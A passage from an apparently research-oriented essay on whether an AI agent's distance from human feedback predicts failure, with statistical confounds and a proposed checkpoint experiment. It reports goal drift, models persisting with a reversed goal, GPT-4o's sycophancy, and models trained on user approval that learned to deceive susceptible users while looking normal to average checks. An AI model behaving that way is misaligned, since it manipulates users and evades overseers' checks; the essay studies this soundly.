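| Not logged | How carefully she read the plan, and whether any tool contained another agent | Absent |

Shi and DiFranzo follow a delegated action from permission to recovery and the chance to contest the result. The template covers only some of these stages, so an incident report should also describe the stakes, whether anyone restored the records, and how the affected customers could complain.

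## Testing whether distance predicts failure

The distance profiles a company records for its agents' actions are worth keeping if they predict failures in new runs better than what the company already knows, namely the task's length, its difficulty and the model doing it.

Those three already predict a lot. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, cite a predictor that used only fixed features of coding tasks, before any agent had started work, and scored an AUC of 0.841 on new tasks. (An AUC of 0.5 means that a predictor ranks runs no better than guessing.)

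They also give an example of how such scores mislead. An agent ran two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the easier task and 90% to every run of the harder one has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUC is 0.50 because every run gets the same score.

The same thing happens in large datasets. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUC involve different tasks or different models, so knowing only how often each model fails each task can give an AUC of up to 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that watched the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. They did better later in a run and with weaker agents.

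A count of actions since the last human input could also seem to predict failure only because hard tasks tend to take more actions. Whether longer runs fail more often depends on which runs are compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but the pattern often reversed when comparing different agents on the same task.

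A fair test would first forecast failure from task, model and length alone, then check whether adding the distance measurements improves the forecasts for tasks and models not used in the fitting.

Distance could pass this test and still be a poor way to identify which runs will fail. Suppose half of an agent's runs stay close to human input and fail 10% of the time, while the other half move far from it and fail 15% of the time. Even if distance causes the whole difference, its AUC is only 0.56. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping suspect runs early becomes worthwhile only at a within-task AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Distance is more likely to help a company decide where to put checkpoints than which runs to stop.

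### Which failure to predict

Whether distance predicts failure may depend on what counts as a failure. *MASDRIFT* found that deeper delegation chains finished more of the work but broke the user's limits more often, so more hand-offs would predict more broken limits and fewer unfinished tasks in the same data. The pooled automation experiments found a similar split, with better routine performance but worse recovery after a breakdown.

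Wrong results are the failures hardest to separate from the effects of task difficulty, since an agent that can't solve a problem will get it wrong however closely someone watches. Difficulty would be a less plausible explanation for a rise in instruction violations with distance, because obeying "delete nothing without my approval" takes little skill.

Unwanted irreversible effects matter most and are the hardest to study. In 92 of the 95 failed runs examined by Wang, Wen and colleagues, no action touched a system that anyone else used. Those runs would therefore provide almost no data for fitting a predictor of failures such as deleted records or leaked addresses. It makes sense to test each kind of failure separately and to choose the main one before looking at the data.

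### Length alone can produce the pattern

The main rival explanation is that longer tasks simply offer more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted this idea to METR's task data. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person, then

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes succeeds at 84% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Ord's suggested reason is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole.

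Suppose this agent gets one instruction at the start and takes two actions for every minute the work would take a person. A 15-minute task ends 30 actions from feedback and fails 16% of the time, while a two-hour task ends 240 actions from feedback and fails 75% of the time. On a chart, the failure rate would rise steeply with actions since feedback, even though feedback has no effect in this model. If the user repeated the instruction halfway through the longer task, the run would end 120 actions from feedback but still fail 75% of the time.

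When nobody intervenes during a run, an action's position in the task equals its distance from the opening instruction, so no statistical adjustment can separate the two.

Something similar may explain the damage that Laban and colleagues found in repeatedly edited documents.

Ord has since dropped the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts that a Weibull curve describes the data better:

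chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this counts against the distance hypothesis, because an agent would become less likely to fail at each further step.

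*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish that the risk of failure changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5% per minute. After an hour, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1% per minute, even though the risk stayed constant within each task.

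Zhao's solution is to run the same task repeatedly. Under his model, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. For a 30-minute task, that equivalent length is 60 minutes if the failure rate is constant (*k* = 1), 42 minutes if it rises during the task (*k* = 2), and 120 minutes if it falls (*k* = 0.5).

When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older data release, runs from separate batches were evidence against a constant or falling rate for all five leading models. In the newer release, they were evidence against it for three of the five. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, there was no such evidence for any of the ten leading models.

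Even a clear result could mean either that the agent's risk of failure rises as it works or that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. Zhao's data can't distinguish these explanations, and he recommends testing the same task at several lengths. For now, I'd treat the direction of the effect as unknown. Any distance measure still has to predict failure better than task length does.

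### Length is an imperfect control

Adjusting for task length helps only if length tracks difficulty well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, although it rises fairly steadily outside that range. An adjustment that assumes a steady rise throughout would get the baseline wrong.

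The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the estimated time horizons by 28–47%. If recorded length is a noisy measure of difficulty, adjusting for it doesn't remove all the effect of difficulty. A distance measure can then seem to predict failure just because it correlates with the difficulty that remains.

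The shape of the curve matters as well, especially for rare failures. METR (2026) uses a log-logistic curve, in which the longest task an agent completes with probability *p* is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where *h* is the length it completes half the time and *β* sets the steepness. With *β* = 1, the length for 80% success is a quarter of *h*, and for 99% it is 1/99 of *h*. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% figure 20 times lower than the log-logistic one does, and that the data don't show which is right. Much useful work needs at least that reliability.

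METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), make task length alone look even less adequate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

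Some work is therefore hard for models because it requires judgement, however long it takes a person. Time horizons also rest on the assumption that nobody intervenes during the task, so they can't show what an intervention would have changed.

Comparing runs of the same task avoids most of these problems, because its length and difficulty are the same in every run.

### What a checkpoint could interrupt

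Distance from a person matters more for some kinds of failure in long runs than for others. Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled their 95 failed runs with overlapping patterns, four of which are relevant here. The last column below is an inference from their definitions, since nobody reran these runs with a checkpoint in place.

| Pattern | What happens | Failed runs | What a checkpoint could do |
|---|---|---|---|
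| Repeated exposure | More steps give more chances for an error | 38 | Repair past errors, but leave the next step just as risky |
| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong belief or result and reuses it | 74 | Stop the reuse, if someone finds the error and the agent drops it |
| Drift | The agent moves away from a stated goal, plan or policy | 36 | Restate the goal, plan or policy |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | 23 | Prevent the later errors, if it comes early enough |

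Repeated exposure, which is close to the half-life model, gives no reason to expect risk per action to rise after the last human input. The other three do, because in each an uncorrected problem makes later actions worse.

There is some direct evidence that earlier errors lead to later ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who gave a model the knowledge and plan it needed, then put errors into its record of earlier outputs and found that its later accuracy fell. They also cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The second result is weaker evidence because harder tasks could have caused both the failed edit and the lower success rate afterwards.

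An illustrative model from the same paper shows how much recovery can matter. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about 60% avoid it.

Real checkpoints may achieve much less. In 34 of the 95 failed runs, an agent responded to a problem, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully fixed the underlying error. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so an agent restored to an earlier state would have repeated it.

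Claude judged from the logs that human review would have reached the problem in 31 runs, compared with 70 for an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored. These are only judgements, and the original systems had no people in them, so I wouldn't put much weight on the gap, but they are a reason to specify what a person can see and change at a checkpoint.

### Goal drift over long runs

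Drift is the pattern that most naturally fits the distance hypothesis. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents showed some tendency to drift further in long tasks that required them to adapt under pressure. The paper links this partly to agents increasingly copying patterns from their own history.

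Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund and had orders to maximise profit, while news and messages pushed it towards cutting emissions. Their measure was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent scores 0.2 if it has 80% of its budget in stocks that fit the goal and 20% in stocks that don't. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model stayed at or very near zero.

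Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The same models had handled 30 steps of their own without trouble, so the content of the earlier steps seems to have mattered more than their number.

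Length did matter in one version, where the agents had to reduce emissions first and then switch to profit. Models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's history drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. But the longer history also contained more examples of the old goal, so contamination could again explain the difference.

In a further test, the most recent instruction wasn't always the most influential. After 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions to reverse its goal, without a message announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs when it could reason first.

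These results are evidence against a simple rule that agents drift as steps accumulate. But they come from 2025 models and only ten random variations per stock-trading experiment, and thirty steps is short by current standards. A hospital triage version also suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

### Why usage data mislead

Companies have records of millions of real agent runs, but any relationship between distance and failure in those records would be hard to interpret because people decide how closely to watch the agents.

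Suppose a company has 100 risky tasks and 100 routine ones. Without close supervision, 20% of the risky tasks and 2% of the routine ones fail, and close supervision halves both rates. Staff closely supervise 80 of the risky tasks but only 10 of the routine ones.

| | Tasks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely supervised | 90 | 8.1 | 9.0% |
| Left alone | 110 | 5.8 | 5.3% |

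Suppose supervision halves the risk of failure for every supervised task, but supervised tasks still fail more often because people chose to supervise the riskier ones. An analyst could correct for this by analyzing risky and routine tasks separately, but real records rarely include everything that led people to consider a task risky.

Experience causes a similar problem, since the expert users who set off longer chains of actions may also have written better prompts and known which tasks to hand over.

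The timing of feedback can also be misleading. People intervene when they see trouble, as Summer Yue did with her email agent, so feedback can cluster around the worst actions in a run without having caused them.

A software update that changes only how often an agent asks for approval could provide better evidence, since it affects cautious and careless users alike. But when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, an automated check replaced most approval prompts, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of fewer prompts with the effect of the check.

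### When close feedback made things worse

The distance hypothesis also has to account for systems that failed because they followed human feedback too closely. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

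By most measures in a distance profile, those ratings were close to the behaviour they shaped. They came from users in real conversations, so coverage was high, and they influenced the model enough to contribute to a visible change. The problem was that people sometimes reward agreement when they would be better off without it. The shopping experiment with hindsight ratings revealed a similar weakness in immediate approval.

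Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users whose approval they could win that way. In one therapy conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his week.

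The models did this even when only 2% of the users were susceptible. They learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else, so a check of average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often such behaviour occurs in products.

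Both cases affect how to test the hypothesis. Someone other than the person giving the feedback has to judge the outcome, because if user approval counted as success, a manipulative agent would score well and close feedback would look excellent. The cases also suggest measuring the quality of feedback separately from its distance. The advice chats in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest the same, since they worked well despite looking very unlike the tests.

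### Randomising the last checkpoint

The most convincing experiment would keep the model, task and total length the same and randomize when the last human input arrives. Suppose a version of the customer-records task lasts 60 actions, and at action 55 the agent can either delete some records or ask permission. The last checkpoint comes after action 10 in a random half of the runs and after action 50 in the rest. The decision then comes at the same point in every run, but either 45 or 5 actions after the last human input.

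The outcome should be what happens at that decision, because counting failures anywhere in the run could hide a real effect. If the risk of each action rises in proportion to the number of actions since the last input, the total added risk depends roughly on the sum of the squares of the number of actions before and after the checkpoint. In a 60-action run, a checkpoint after action 10 gives 10² + 50² = 2,600, and one after action 50 gives the same total. Checkpoints between those two give lower totals, with a minimum of 30² + 30² = 1,800 at the halfway point.

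The checkpoint's content matters too. A person who reviews the work after action 50 sees more of it, and can repair more mistakes, than one who reviews it after action 10. To isolate the effect of distance, the person should send the same short restatement of the rule at either point. Other groups of runs could have a pause with no message, or a full review in which the person can correct the work. Comparing the groups would show whether the agent benefits from the reminder, the repairs, or just the pause.

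Scorers should see the agent's actions and the final state of the database, with the checkpoint messages and times removed. They should also count every run in the group it was randomly assigned to. A run that breaks down at action 20 never reaches a checkpoint after action 50, and dropping such runs would make the late group's results look better than they are.

If the true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p* is their average, the number of runs needed in each group is

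n = (1.96·√(2p(1−p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% failure rate and a 15% one at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 686 runs per group. Rare failures need far more runs, with about 7,750 per group to tell 1% from 1.5%.

Spending all 686 runs on one task would be a mistake, because the answer might apply only to that task. Forty-nine tasks with 14 runs each in both groups would use the same number of runs and show whether the effect varies between tasks. If it varies a lot, adding tasks will help more than adding runs per task. Repeating the experiment with several models would then allow the forecasting test, in which researchers estimate the effect on some tasks and models and predict failures on the rest.

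No published experiment seems to do all this, but several from 2025 and 2026 do parts of it. The compaction experiment with the email agent tested a repeated instruction. Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested pauses at chosen points, but to save time rather than prevent harm.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether the placement of input matters. In their live tool-use test, a simulated user changed the requirements during the conversation. When the user didn't restate the final version at the end, the agent's partial-credit score was 0.103 lower than when it received the final task directly. This gap didn't appear when the user restated the requirements near the end, but the share of tasks the agent completed perfectly didn't change. The restatement also clarified which requirements still applied, which may explain the benefit better than its timing does.

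More frequent intervention could also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor predicted failures well on recorded runs, but acting on its warnings could reduce success by disrupting runs that would have succeeded. The checkpoint experiment should therefore be able to detect an effect in either direction, and report how often checkpoints caused such failures.
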